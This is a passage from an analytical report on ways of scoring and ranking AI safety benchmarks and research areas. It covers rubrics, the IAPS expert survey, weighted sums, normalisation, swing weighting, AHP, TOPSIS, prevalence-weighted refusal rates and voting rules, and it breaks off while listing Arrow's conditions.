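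The two rubrics may still be related. Only about 14 benchmarks appear on both lists, and with 14 a correlation has to be above roughly 0.53 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would fail to detect it more often than not. Some relationship would not be surprising, because BenchRisk took 19 of its mitigations from BetterBench. The comparison does show that a good score on one rubric does not guarantee a good score on the other, so a buyer should first decide which rubric was written for readers like them.

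### What alignment benchmarks do not score

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) designed a rubric that, unlike the previous two, covers whether a benchmark tests how people and an AI system work together. It scores a benchmark 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (explicitly measured) on each of eight dimensions.

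| Dimension | What the benchmark would have to score |
|---|---|
| Specification handling | Clarifying an unclear request |
| Process steerability | Letting the user control how the system reaches an answer |
| Verification support | Helping the user check the answer |
| Multi-turn retention | Remembering what the user said earlier |
| Grounding | Keeping a shared understanding with the user |
| Repair burden | Who has to do the work when something goes wrong |
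| Personalisation | Adapting to what matters for this user |
| Workflow realism | Working under the rules of a real job |

None of the eleven benchmarks in the main audit scored any points for verification support, and neither did the five added later. Of the eleven, only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's policies, scored any points for process steerability, and it got a 1. Four benchmarks tested interaction, but each covered a different part of it. For example, CURATe got top marks for retention and personalisation, and Rifts got them for specification handling and grounding.

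A zero here isn't necessarily a defect. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions and was never meant to show whether users can check the answers. The zero matters if a company uses a good TruthfulQA score to claim that its medical chatbot is safe for patients, who may need to notice when the chatbot is wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues also found that support for verification depends on more than the model. In a blinded test with 180 transcripts, an instruction to support verification raised one model to the top score but left another unchanged.

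Two trained coders from outside the author team scored every benchmark. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 across all 16 benchmarks, much higher than BenchRisk's 0.53. It was only 0.577 for specification handling, where they had trouble telling incidental clarification from clarification that the benchmark measures. Dimensions on which nearly every benchmark scores zero raise the overall figure because they are easy to agree on, so 0.577 is the better guide for readers who mainly care about specification handling.

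The coders also chose the lower score in borderline cases, so a dimension is somewhat more likely to look absent, but a column without even a 1 is still strong evidence of a gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting the results as a profile instead of a single score, so that no one has to decide how much personalisation makes up for a lack of verification support.

### Importance times tractability

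Funders usually want a ranking, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, produced one for areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to judge 105 areas, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated their agreement with two statements about the areas in those categories, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

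- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm means the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

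O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a score called promise, which can be at most 25. These were the top five areas, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
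| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The definition of tractability puts long programmes at a disadvantage. An expert might believe that a project to build tamper-proof chips would prevent most theft of AI models but would need $200 million and six years. That expert should give it 5 for importance and perhaps 1 for tractability, because $10 million over two years would pay for little more than the plans. Its promise would be 5, less than half that of a modest project with ratings of 3 and 4, even if the chips were the best possible use of $200 million.

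Access control, which includes limiting who can reach a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), had a similar result. Its importance score of 4.75 was among the highest in the survey, but it ranked 44th because its tractability score was 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this problem, list such areas separately as long-term opportunities, and recommend larger programmes for several of them. A foundation with $10 million can reasonably use the main ranking, but the list of long-term opportunities is a better starting point for a government with $500 million.

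The two statements are also mismatched in a less obvious way. The importance statement is about solving the whole problem, while the tractability statement only requires measurable progress. Suppose $10 million would solve half of one problem, and the same amount would solve 2 per cent of another, equally important problem. If 2 per cent is enough to measure and seems significant to the experts, both areas could get 5 for tractability and the same promise score, though the money would do 25 times as much good in the first.

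### What three raters can support

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations rank second based on three people's answers. Their average importance is 4.67, so two people must have answered 5 and one 4. If one of them had given a point less, the average would have been 4.33 and the promise about 18.8 (4.33 × 4.33), below the areas ranked third, fourth and fifth.

More raters make a score steadier. Sixteen experts rated the sixth area, which deals with detecting hidden abilities in models. One point less from one of them would have lowered its promise by only 0.27, compared with 1.44 for the area in second place. (Even so, it would have fallen to seventh, because the scores are so close together.)

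If the three raters are a random sample of experts and the two sets of ratings vary independently, the score of 20.22 has a standard error of at least 2.1. A score two standard errors lower would be about 16, roughly that of the area in 20th place. The survey is therefore decent evidence that these evaluations belong near the top, but not that they rank second.

The raters were not a random sample. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and they chose their own categories, so different people rated different areas. Researchers who work on evaluations may be more optimistic about their own field than theorists are about theirs, or more generous with high ratings. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous, and they describe the results as directional.

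The ranking also leaves out 29 areas that had too few ratings, including every area in the categories of privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability. Hardly any of the experts rated privacy research, for example, so its absence from the 76 ranked areas doesn't mean they thought little of it.

An average can also suggest mild approval when experts strongly disagree. Twelve experts rated work on verifiable and robust AI architectures, with averages of 3.92 and 3.33. The variances were 2.63 and 2.97, so ratings were typically more than a point and a half away from the average. For monitoring AI agents, the variances were only 0.50 and 0.44. A funder might want to hear the arguments on both sides before rejecting an area that some experts consider essential and others nearly worthless.

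### Multiplying ordinal ratings

Answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are ordinal, which means they have an order but no fixed distances between them. The step from neutral to agree may not be as large as the step from agree to strongly agree, but averaging the answers treats the steps as equal. Multiplying the averages also treats the scale as having a true zero, as length and money do, so that a 4 is twice as much as a 2.

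The numbers 1 to 5 are a convention, and 0 to 4 would have served equally well, but the choice can affect the ranking. With the published numbers, research on the mechanisms and limits of models' reasoning came 12th (5.00 × 3.50 = 17.50), ahead of research on evaluation methods in 14th place (4.14 × 4.20 = 17.40). If "strongly disagree" counted as 0 and "strongly agree" as 4, the same answers would put research on evaluation methods ahead (3.14 × 3.20 = 10.06) of research on models' reasoning (4.00 × 2.50 = 10.00).

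Multiplying the averages can also produce a score that doesn't match any rater's judgment. Suppose one expert gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. Each expert's own product is 5, so both think the area is a poor investment. But the averages are 3 and 3, and their product is 9.

Multiplying scores makes sense when they measure actual quantities. If solving a problem would save 1,000 lives and a grant would solve a tenth of it, the grant would save 100 lives. But "agree" is not a number of lives or a share of a problem. Asking experts to estimate those quantities directly would make the product meaningful, though their estimates might be far off. BenchRisk has a milder form of the same problem. Its severities run from 0 to 1 and have a real zero, but its experts chose them with the help of four verbal categories, and a severity of 0.8 probably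 isn't exactly twice as bad as one of 0.4.

Multiplying ordinal ratings can still be useful. If every rater scores two areas and rates the same one higher on both importance and tractability, that area comes out ahead whatever numbers stand for the answers. The choice of numbers matters when one area is better on importance and the other on tractability, which is also when a funder most needs help.

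### Later surveys

A more recent ranking tries to give the answers real distances. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked 14 experts at a workshop to rate the importance of AI security projects from 1 to 5. They then replaced the five ratings with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that the experts had in front of them. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts of a suitable size. The final score for each of 68 projects was

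cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The new numbers can reverse a ranking. If all 14 experts give one project a 4, its average is 4 before the change and 10 after it. If two experts give another project a 5 and the other twelve give it a 3, its average is 3.29 before the change but 15.1 after it, so it now ranks higher. This makes sense if a 5 stands for ten times as much as a 4, but it gives a lot of influence to a few enthusiasts, since one expert moving from a 4 to a 5 raises a project's new average by 6.4 points.

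The rest of the formula matters just as much. A public hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, although its importance was only 8.75. A framework for managing the risks of AI agents had an importance of 33.14 but a cost-effectiveness of 0.84. The "+ 1" reflects an assumption that all efforts share a project's value equally, so a newcomer's score halves if one effort already exists. That seems reasonable if two teams are writing the same guide, but less so if they are testing different security flaws.

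Protecting hardware looked important but demanding, as it did in the IAPS survey. Confidential computing, which shields a model's weights and data while a computer is using them, came fourth for importance but missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness. In the IAPS survey, it scored 4.57 for importance but came 23rd. The agreement is encouraging because one group rated what a fixed sum would achieve and the other rated effort. Both scores would still be too low for a project that was worth its high cost if the experts' scales understated its benefit.

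There is also a conflict of interest, because several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, and the recommendations include standards for both. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and independent reviewers checked whether the method could favour the authors' interests. This review is a useful safeguard, but Irregular's researchers still helped design the interviews and the workshop that produced the list of projects.

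*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger survey, a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts judged how severe the risks are, who is vulnerable and who is responsible. Their typical estimates of harm were similar, but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The study could improve a funder's estimates of importance but not of tractability, because it was not designed to cover work on reducing the risks.

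Another approach is to do without scores. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the organisers sent a draft to dozens of researchers and officials, revised it over several rounds of comments, and wrote up the points of broad agreement. This avoids false precision, and nobody has to decide whether a 5 is worth ten times as much as a 4. But a funder who can afford only one of two agreed priorities still needs another way to choose between them.

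## Weights, scales and trade-off rates

Most comparisons combine the scores with a weighted sum. For an option x and k criteria, the total is

V(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₖsₖ(x),

where s₁(x) is the option's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. To put different units on one scale, analysts often use min-max normalisation:

s(x) = (value of x − worst value) / (best value − worst value).

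The best option on each criterion then gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The same formula works for cost, where the best value is the lowest.

A weight means nothing without the range it applies to. If coverage runs from 50 to 80 per cent, the range is 30 points, and each point adds a thirtieth of coverage's weight to the total. Comparing that with what a dollar adds gives the trade-off rate that the weights imply:

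price of a coverage point = (coverage weight / coverage range) ÷ (cost weight / cost range).

With equal weights, this is simply the cost range divided by the coverage range.

### How a useless option can change the winner

Suppose a buyer weights coverage, validity and cost equally and has to choose between three new suites, A, B and C. Then a fourth suite, D, comes on the market.

| Suite | Coverage, % | Validity, 0 to 1 | Cost | Total without D | Total with D |
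|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.6 | $40,000 | 0.444 | 0.714 |
| B | 55 | 0.8 | $10,000 | 0.652 | 0.709 |
| C | 50 | 0.5 | $2,000 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| D | 50 | 0.5 | $200,000 | | 0.000 |

Every other suite dominates D, so nobody should buy it. Yet adding it to the list puts A ahead of B.

This happens because D widens the range of costs. Without D, A is the most expensive suite and scores 0 for cost. With D, the range extends to $200,000, so A's $40,000 scores 0.81. B's cost score rises only from 0.79 to 0.96, so a company that sells A would have a good reason to get D onto the list. Adding D also raises the price of a coverage point from about $1,270 ($38,000 / 30) to $6,600 ($198,000 / 30), although the buyer's preferences haven't changed.

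Another common method, the z-score, measures how many standard deviations each value is from the average. It doesn't solve the problem, because B leads without D and A leads narrowly with D.

Fixed reference points do solve this problem. The buyer could let coverage run from 0 to 100 per cent, validity from 0 to 1, and cost from a budget ceiling of $50,000 down to $0. A then scores 0.533, B 0.717 and C 0.653, and these totals stay the same whatever else is on the list. The ceiling still sets the price of a coverage point, now $500 ($50,000 / 100), so the buyer should check that this price seems right. Here the exact figure hardly matters, because A comes first only if the ceiling is above $600,000.

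*Encoder vs Decoder* (Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) lists five requirements for a combined leaderboard score, one of which is that adding a model should barely affect the scores of the others. But its own method measures the gaps between models in standard deviations, so adding a very weak model shrinks the gaps between the others on each dataset where it does badly. With dozens of models the effect is probably small, but with three or four it can change which model ranks first.

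### Asking people for weights

A criterion's weight should reflect how much the options differ on it as well as how important it is. When asked directly how important each criterion is, people tend to answer about the criterion in general and ignore those differences. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of someone buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it can't help the buyer choose and should get a low weight.

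The weights for safety benchmarks also depend on which models are being compared. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark based on regulations and policies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score perfectly on depictions of violence, adult content and child sexual abuse. A buyer choosing between those two models should give all three categories no weight, however serious they are. If the buyer also considers Grok 4.3, which scores 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50, the weights should go back up.

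Swing weighting builds the range into the question. For suites A, B and C, it could go like this.

1. Imagine a suite with the worst value on everything: 50 per cent coverage, a validity of 0.5 and a cost of $40,000.
2. Choose the one criterion you would most like to move from worst to best. Suppose it is coverage, from 50 to 80 per cent. Give this swing 100 points.
3. Compare the other swings with it. Suppose raising validity to 0.8 is worth 80 points and cutting the cost to $2,000 is worth 40.
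4. Divide by the total of 220. The weights are 0.45, 0.36 and 0.18.

B narrowly beats A with these weights, 0.583 to 0.576. Adding D increases the cost swing from $38,000 to $198,000, so a consistent buyer should raise the weight on cost from 40 points to about 208. A buyer who keeps the old weights will pick A instead, 0.723 to 0.614.

Experiments suggest that many people would keep their weights close to the old ones when a range changes. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews studies that measure how far people adjust their weights, using an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. In two of the studies, the average was 0.34. In another, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with questions about trade-offs.

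Monat shows why a partial adjustment may not be enough. A buyer is choosing between an Accord for $16,100, a Saturn for $16,000 and a Cavalier for $15,900. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord is best on all three non-price criteria. But when each criterion is scored from 0 to 10, the Cavalier wins with 7.0 to the Accord's 3.0 (Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord, which seems to be a slip). These weights imply that being best instead of worst on fuel economy, performance and style is worth only $86 in total, which can't make up for the $200 price difference.

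A full adjustment would cut the weight of price to 0.18, and the Accord would win easily. With the adjustment Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the weight of price is 0.51, and the Cavalier still wins, 5.07 to 4.94. The swing-weighting question is better, but people who answer it as they did in that study could still choose the wrong car.

Monat leaves people's importance weights alone and fixes the ends of each scale from the buyer's experience. For instance, a buyer of an expensive television might decide that $6,000 deserves a 0 and $4,000 a 10. Prices of $5,200 and $5,050 then score 4.0 and 4.75, rather than the 0 and 10 they would get if those two prices set the ends of the scale. This works if people have such a range in mind when they say that price is important, which is hard to check. Monat also warns that using swing weights with fixed scales seems to count the range twice.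 This is a risk if the swing-weight question is about the gap between the options while the scores use the fixed scale, but not if both use the fixed scale.

### Asking for prices directly

A buyer can also state trade-offs directly instead of setting weights. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to compensate for doing worse on another, and identifies 12 important mistakes people often make with these trade-offs. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) suggests questions for people who use language models, such as how much they would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds if nothing else changed.

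Suppose the buyer of a safety suite would pay $2,000 for an extra point of coverage and $20,000 for an extra 0.1 of validity. A has 25 more points of coverage than B, worth $50,000. But its validity is 0.2 lower, a loss worth $40,000, and it costs $30,000 more. B is therefore better by $20,000. A would be better only if a point of coverage were worth more than $2,800.

This calculation doesn't use D, so D can't affect it. But the weights that match these prices depend on which options are being compared. Cost should have a weight of 0.24 if the buyer is comparing A, B and C, and 0.62 if D is included. Prices are therefore safer to write down and reuse than weights.

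A constant price also has a drawback, because it assumes that every percentage point of coverage is worth the same. Going from 10 to 20 per cent may matter far more than going from 80 to 90, or a regulator may insist on the last few points. A buyer can set different prices for different parts of the range, but this means answering more questions.

### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare two criteria at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. The answers go into a square matrix. If coverage is twice as important as validity, the cell comparing coverage to validity contains 2, and the cell comparing validity to coverage contains 1/2. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1. When the answers are consistent with each other, the weights reproduce the stated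 ratios. For example, if coverage is twice as important as validity, validity is twice as important as cost, and coverage is four times as important as cost, the weights are 4/7 for coverage, 2/7 for validity and 1/7 for cost.

People's answers usually don't fit together perfectly, so the method includes a check:

consistency ratio = (λ − n) / ((n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of criteria and λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which equals n for perfectly consistent answers. The number r is the average of (λ − n)/(n − 1) for random answers, about 0.58 for three criteria. By convention, the ratio should be no higher than 0.1. Suppose someone says that coverage is twice as important as validity, validity twice as important as cost, and cost twice as important as coverage. The method gives all three equal weights, which looks reasonable, but the consistency ratio is 0.43, so the analyst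 should go back and ask again.

A low consistency ratio shows only that the answers are consistent. The question "how many times more important is coverage than cost?" doesn't specify the ranges of coverage and cost being compared, so someone's answers can be perfectly consistent and still produce weights that imply an absurd price for extra coverage.

The best-known objection to the process is rank reversal. In its original form, the process also compares the options in pairs and gives them shares of each criterion that add up to 1. Suppose suite X is three times as good as Y on coverage, Y is four times as good as X on validity, and the two criteria have equal weights. X gets 0.75 and 0.20, Y gets 0.25 and 0.80, and Y wins by 0.525 to 0.475. If Z, an exact copy of Y, is added, coverage splits 3:1:1 and validity 1:4:4, and X wins with 0.356 to 0.322 for each of the others. Letting a copy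 change the order of X and Y is hard to defend. A later version of the process gives the best option on each criterion a score of 1 instead of a share, so adding a copy no longer changes the order. But a new option that beats all the others on a criterion still changes the scale, as D did with costs.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, use the process without asking anyone to compare criteria. A small language model rates texts, such as product reviews, from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The researchers then take the reviews with the most and the fewest "helpful" votes, and measure how differently the two groups score on each criterion. This distance, d, runs from 0 for identical distributions of scores to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If criterion i has the larger distance, its importance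 relative to criterion j is

1 + 8 × (dᵢ − dⱼ).

Distances of 0.60 and 0.35 therefore make the first criterion three times as important as the second. Distances of 0.30 and 0.05 give the same ratio, although the first criterion then separates the groups six times as well as the second. The 8 fits the results to the traditional scale from 1 to 9 and is not based on reviews.

For software reviews, Bang and colleagues' method gave review length a weight of 0.47, specific detail 0.18 and expertise 0.17. Ordinary regression gave length 0.79 and put negative weights on expertise and detail, which makes less sense. The new method's totals matched the order of helpful votes slightly better than a neural network's did, with a correlation of 0.43 against 0.41. The results are more mixed than Bang and colleagues' claim that their method beats all the alternatives on every dataset and measure. On a set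 of news summaries, the neural network was marginally ahead on the same correlation, and on tweets about depression, regression was more accurate.

The consistency ratio never went above 0.04 in their checks, but this is less reassuring than it would be for human answers because all the comparisons come from the same short list of distances. The weights also measure what separates popular reviews from unpopular ones, which may not be what a reader should value. Weighting safety criteria in the same way by the number of user complaints would give very little weight to a harm that users rarely notice.

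### How far a strength can make up for a weakness

In a weighted sum, a large enough strength can make up for any weakness. The weighted geometric mean limits this by multiplying the scores:

G(x) = s₁(x)^w₁ × s₂(x)^w₂ × … × sₖ(x)^wₖ.

When scores are multiplied, a 0 on any criterion makes the overall score 0. If all scores are above 0, a strength can still offset a weakness, but only in proportion. With two equally weighted criteria, a suite whose score on one halves must double its score on the other to keep the same overall score.

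Other rules measure how far an option is from an ideal point, which has the best value on every criterion. TOPSIS, a popular method of this kind, also uses the distance from the worst point:

TOPSIS score = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from ideal).

This example applies the rules to three suites, with equal weights on coverage and validity. The ideal point scores 1 on both criteria, and the worst point scores 0 on both.

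| Rule | P: 0.9 and 0.2 | Q: 0.5 and 0.5 | R: 1.0 and 0.0 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | P |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Q |
| Distance from ideal (lower is better) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 1.00 | Q |
| TOPSIS | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | P |

TOPSIS gives the same result as the arithmetic mean here, because the lopsided suites are further from both the worst point and the ideal. Every option that averages 0.5 gets a TOPSIS score of 0.5, even R, which has no validity at all. TOPSIS is therefore no stricter about weaknesses than an average in this setting, although it may sound stricter.

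Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tests a stricter rule that depends almost entirely on the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal, so improving anything except the worst criterion barely helps. Frommann also shows a limitation of weighted sums that no choice of weights can fix. On a set of designs where balanced compromises have slightly worse averages than the extremes, one of the two extreme designs scored highest under all 99 weightings he tried. The same can happen with suites. Suppose one suite scores 1 and 0, another 0 and 1, and a third 0.45 on both. The third is non-dominated and has the highest geometric mean, but it can never have the highest weighted sum, because one of the other two always gets at least 0.5.

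The stricter rules depend even more on the choice of scale. With min-max scores, the geometric mean gives 0 to any suite that is the worst on even one criterion. Before D is added, A scores 0 because it is the most expensive, and B wins with 0.51. After D is added, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.54. A multiplicative rule therefore needs a scale on which 0 means "worthless", and being the most expensive of three suites doesn't make A worthless.

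Distances also depend on the choice of units. With raw percentages and costs in thousands of dollars, B is the closest of the first three suites to the ideal. With costs in dollars, C is the closest, because cost then outweighs everything else. Mogami and Tanabe (2026), in *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest*, found the same disagreement in optimisation research. Of ten earlier studies that let users name a preferred point, four looked for solutions near that point on normalised scales and six on the original ones. In an example where one criterion had a scale ten times as large as the other, the two approaches led to quite different solutions. Dominance gave the same answer on both scales, since it depends only on which value is better.

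### Letting users set the weights

No single set of weights suits every reader of a leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a programmer working on a multiplayer game cares more about speed than a researcher does, because reviewers may reject the researcher's paper if its model isn't the most accurate. They suggest that leaderboards publish each model's size, speed and energy use, and let readers change the weights and re-rank the models.

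*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) presents a leaderboard whose Dynascore combines a model's performance with its speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other four share the rest, but readers can change these weights. To put all five on one scale, Ma and colleagues estimate exchange rates from the models themselves.

1. Sort the models by performance.
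2. For each pair of neighbours, divide the difference in memory by the difference in performance.
3. Average the results. This gives the number of gigabytes that count as equal to one point of performance.
4. Divide each model's memory savings by that number.

These rates depend on which models developers happened to submit, so they may have little to do with the trade-offs readers would accept. They can also be very unstable. On one task, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the models T5 and ALBERT were only 0.13 points apart in performance, but T5 used 8.44 gigabytes more memory. That pair alone implies 65 gigabytes per point and raises the average for the seven models to about 12. Saving a gigabyte is therefore worth about 0.08 points. Without T5, it would have been worth about 0.96 points, more than ten times as much. The leading model, DeBERTa, would still have come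 first, but its lead over RoBERTa would have shrunk from 0.22 to about 0.06. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores change as models join, and they call the rates a starting point for readers to adjust.

The leaderboard gives performance half the weight by default because equal weights would favour models that run efficiently but are useless. One baseline always gives the most common answer, so it scores 100 for both fairness and robustness, which the leaderboard measures by changing names, pronouns or spelling and checking whether the answer stays the same. Readers who change the weights with the sliders may end up favouring poor models too. In one example, splitting the weight between accuracy, speed and memory lifts a simple model called FastText from last place to third, although its accuracy is 53 per cent and T5's is 73. That ranking may suit someone with a very small computer. The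 sliders would be more useful if they also showed the trade-off rate, such as how many points of accuracy the reader is giving up for each gigabyte of memory saved.

A leaderboard's creators can also set the weights themselves, as Artificial Analysis still did for its index in 2026. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) proposes ranking search systems by Dynascore. The leaderboard's creator chooses the weights and may remove systems that miss a minimum requirement before ranking the rest.

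*AIR-BENCH Live* shows how a benchmark can weight topics implicitly. It reports scores by category and tests each model with two prompts per narrow risk in each of four languages, so its 2,680 prompts cover 335 risks. An average over all the prompts would therefore give more weight to topics that the designers divided into more risks. This version added 21 risks, mostly in security and synthetic media, so those topics would gain weight. Readers can change the weights by selecting only the prompts for one jurisdiction or language, which gives all the others a weight of zero.

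### Taking weights from real use

Another option is to weight each kind of harm by how often it comes up. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark by the share of real queries that involve that harm:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), the predecessor of *AIR-BENCH Live*, and the prevalences come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. The results are for Claude 3 Haiku.

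| Content | Refusal rate | Prevalence, % | Unrefused requests per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Hate | 0.951 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Violence | 0.848 | 0.79 | 12 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93 | 115 |

The main table in the paper by Yu and colleagues differs from this one. It gives violence a refusal rate of 0.806 and a result of 115 per 10,000, and sexual content 0.848 and 12. Those results don't follow from the prevalences next to them, since for violence 0.194 × 0.79 per cent is only about 15 per 10,000. Swapping the two prevalences would make the arithmetic work, but *WildChat* confirms that they are in the right rows. The paper's appendix shows that the main table instead swaps the refusal rates and results. The highest exposure is therefore to sexual content, not to violence, as the paper states.

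Yu and colleagues' claim that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models holds within each kind of content, because the adjustment multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but it doesn't hold for a total across kinds. Averaged equally over the four kinds of content, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85.1 per cent of requests and the smaller Llama 3 model 82.9 per cent, so Opus looks safer. Weighted by prevalence, Opus lets through about 200 requests per 10,000 queries and Llama about 137. The order reverses because sexual content has 86 per cent of the weight and Llama refuses more of it than Opus does.

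The prevalences depend heavily on whose conversations they come from. *WildChat* collected its data through a free, anonymous chatbot and warns that this may have attracted more toxic requests. It also reports that in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share, 0.08 per cent was sexual and 0.06 per cent violent. With those figures, Haiku's exposure to sexual content would be less than twice its exposure to violence, instead of almost ten times. Hate and self-harm both round to 0.00 per cent in ShareGPT, so a model could fail every test on them without penalty. A company would do better to take the prevalences from its own logs.

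Even with perfect logs, the adjustment treats every unrefused request as equally bad. On the *WildChat* figures, a failure on self-harm would have to be about 119 times as harmful as a failure on sexual content for the two to have equal weight. Many people would say it is, especially since some of the sexual requests may be for harmless fiction. Yu and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks could sample prompts in proportion to prevalence. If 2,680 prompts were split this way across these four kinds of content, only 19 would be about self-harm, too few to reliably estimate the failure rate that may matter most.

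For these reasons, Yu and colleagues extend the formula to failure rate × prevalence × severity. Their example, which they stress is only an illustration, estimates what copyright violations would cost a platform with about three million queries a year. They assume that 1 per cent of queries are jailbreak attempts to extract copyrighted text, that 1 per cent of those succeed, and that one success in 1,000 leads to a payment. With a typical award of about $32,000, the expected cost is around $10,000 a year. But that typical award is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, in effect a geometric mean, and an expected cost requires the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is higher because awards in the court data ranged from hundreds of dollars to millions, and a few very large ones raise it. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the arithmetic mean is more than ten times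 as high, and the expected cost is over $100,000 a year.

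## Combining rankings by voting rules

The choice of scales and weights can decide which option wins a weighted sum. Voting rules from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, need neither. They treat each criterion as a voter that ranks the options from best to worst, then combine the rankings. A buyer only has to know that one suite is cheaper than another, not how much coverage a pound should buy. The method also suits alignment proposals, because someone may be confident that debate would perform better than microscope AI without having a number for either. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) calls this the ordinal approach and adding up scores the utilitarian one.

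Rankings ignore the size of the gaps between options. A suite that covers 81 per cent of the risks gets the same vote whether the suite it is compared with covers 80 per cent or 20. Voting still involves weights, since giving each criterion one vote weights them all equally. A buyer who cares twice as much about validity as about any other criterion can count the validity ranking twice.

### Three rules on one example

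Suppose a buyer ranks suites X, Y and Z on five criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | X | Y | Z |
| Validity | X | Y | Z |
| Robustness | X | Y | Z |
| Reliability | Y | Z | X |
| Cost | Y | Z | X |

Pairwise majority compares two suites at a time, and the one that is better on more criteria wins. In an example with five criteria, suite X beats both Y and Z by three criteria to two, and Y beats Z by five to zero, so the ranking is X, Y, Z.

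On each criterion, the Borda count gives a suite one point for every rival it beats, so here a first place earns two points and a second place one. X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2, which puts Y first. Many leaderboards use the mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over the tasks or criteria. Without ties, this is the Borda score divided by a constant, so both methods always give the same order. Here the constant is 10, and the win rates are 60, 70 and 20 per cent.

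The Kemeny rule looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the voters. For a candidate ranking r, and voters' rankings r₁ to rₖ, it adds up

K(r) = d(r, r₁) + d(r, r₂) + … + d(r, rₖ),

where d is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The ranking X, Y, Z agrees fully with the first three criteria. It disagrees with each of the other two about X and Y and about X and Z, so its total is 4. The total for Y, X, Z is 5, and the other four rankings do worse. Kemeny therefore agrees with pairwise majority, as it always does when the majority results form a strict ranking.

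Ranking Y first is reasonable, because Y is never worst, while X is worst on two criteria. But Y wins the Borda count only because Z is included. Without Z, X gets 3 points and Y gets 2. Y dominates Z, so nobody should buy Z, and including it only makes X's losses look larger than Y's. If Z costs nearly the same as X, that impression is wrong, and the buyer can't tell this from the rankings.

### Arrow's theorem

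In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet five conditions at once if there are at least two voters and three options. In terms of benchmarks, with criteria as voters and AI models as options, the conditions are:

- Universal domain: the rule works however the criteria happen to rank the models.
- Social ordering: the result is a proper ranking, possibly with ties. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
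- Weak Pareto: if every criterion ranks A above B, so does the result.
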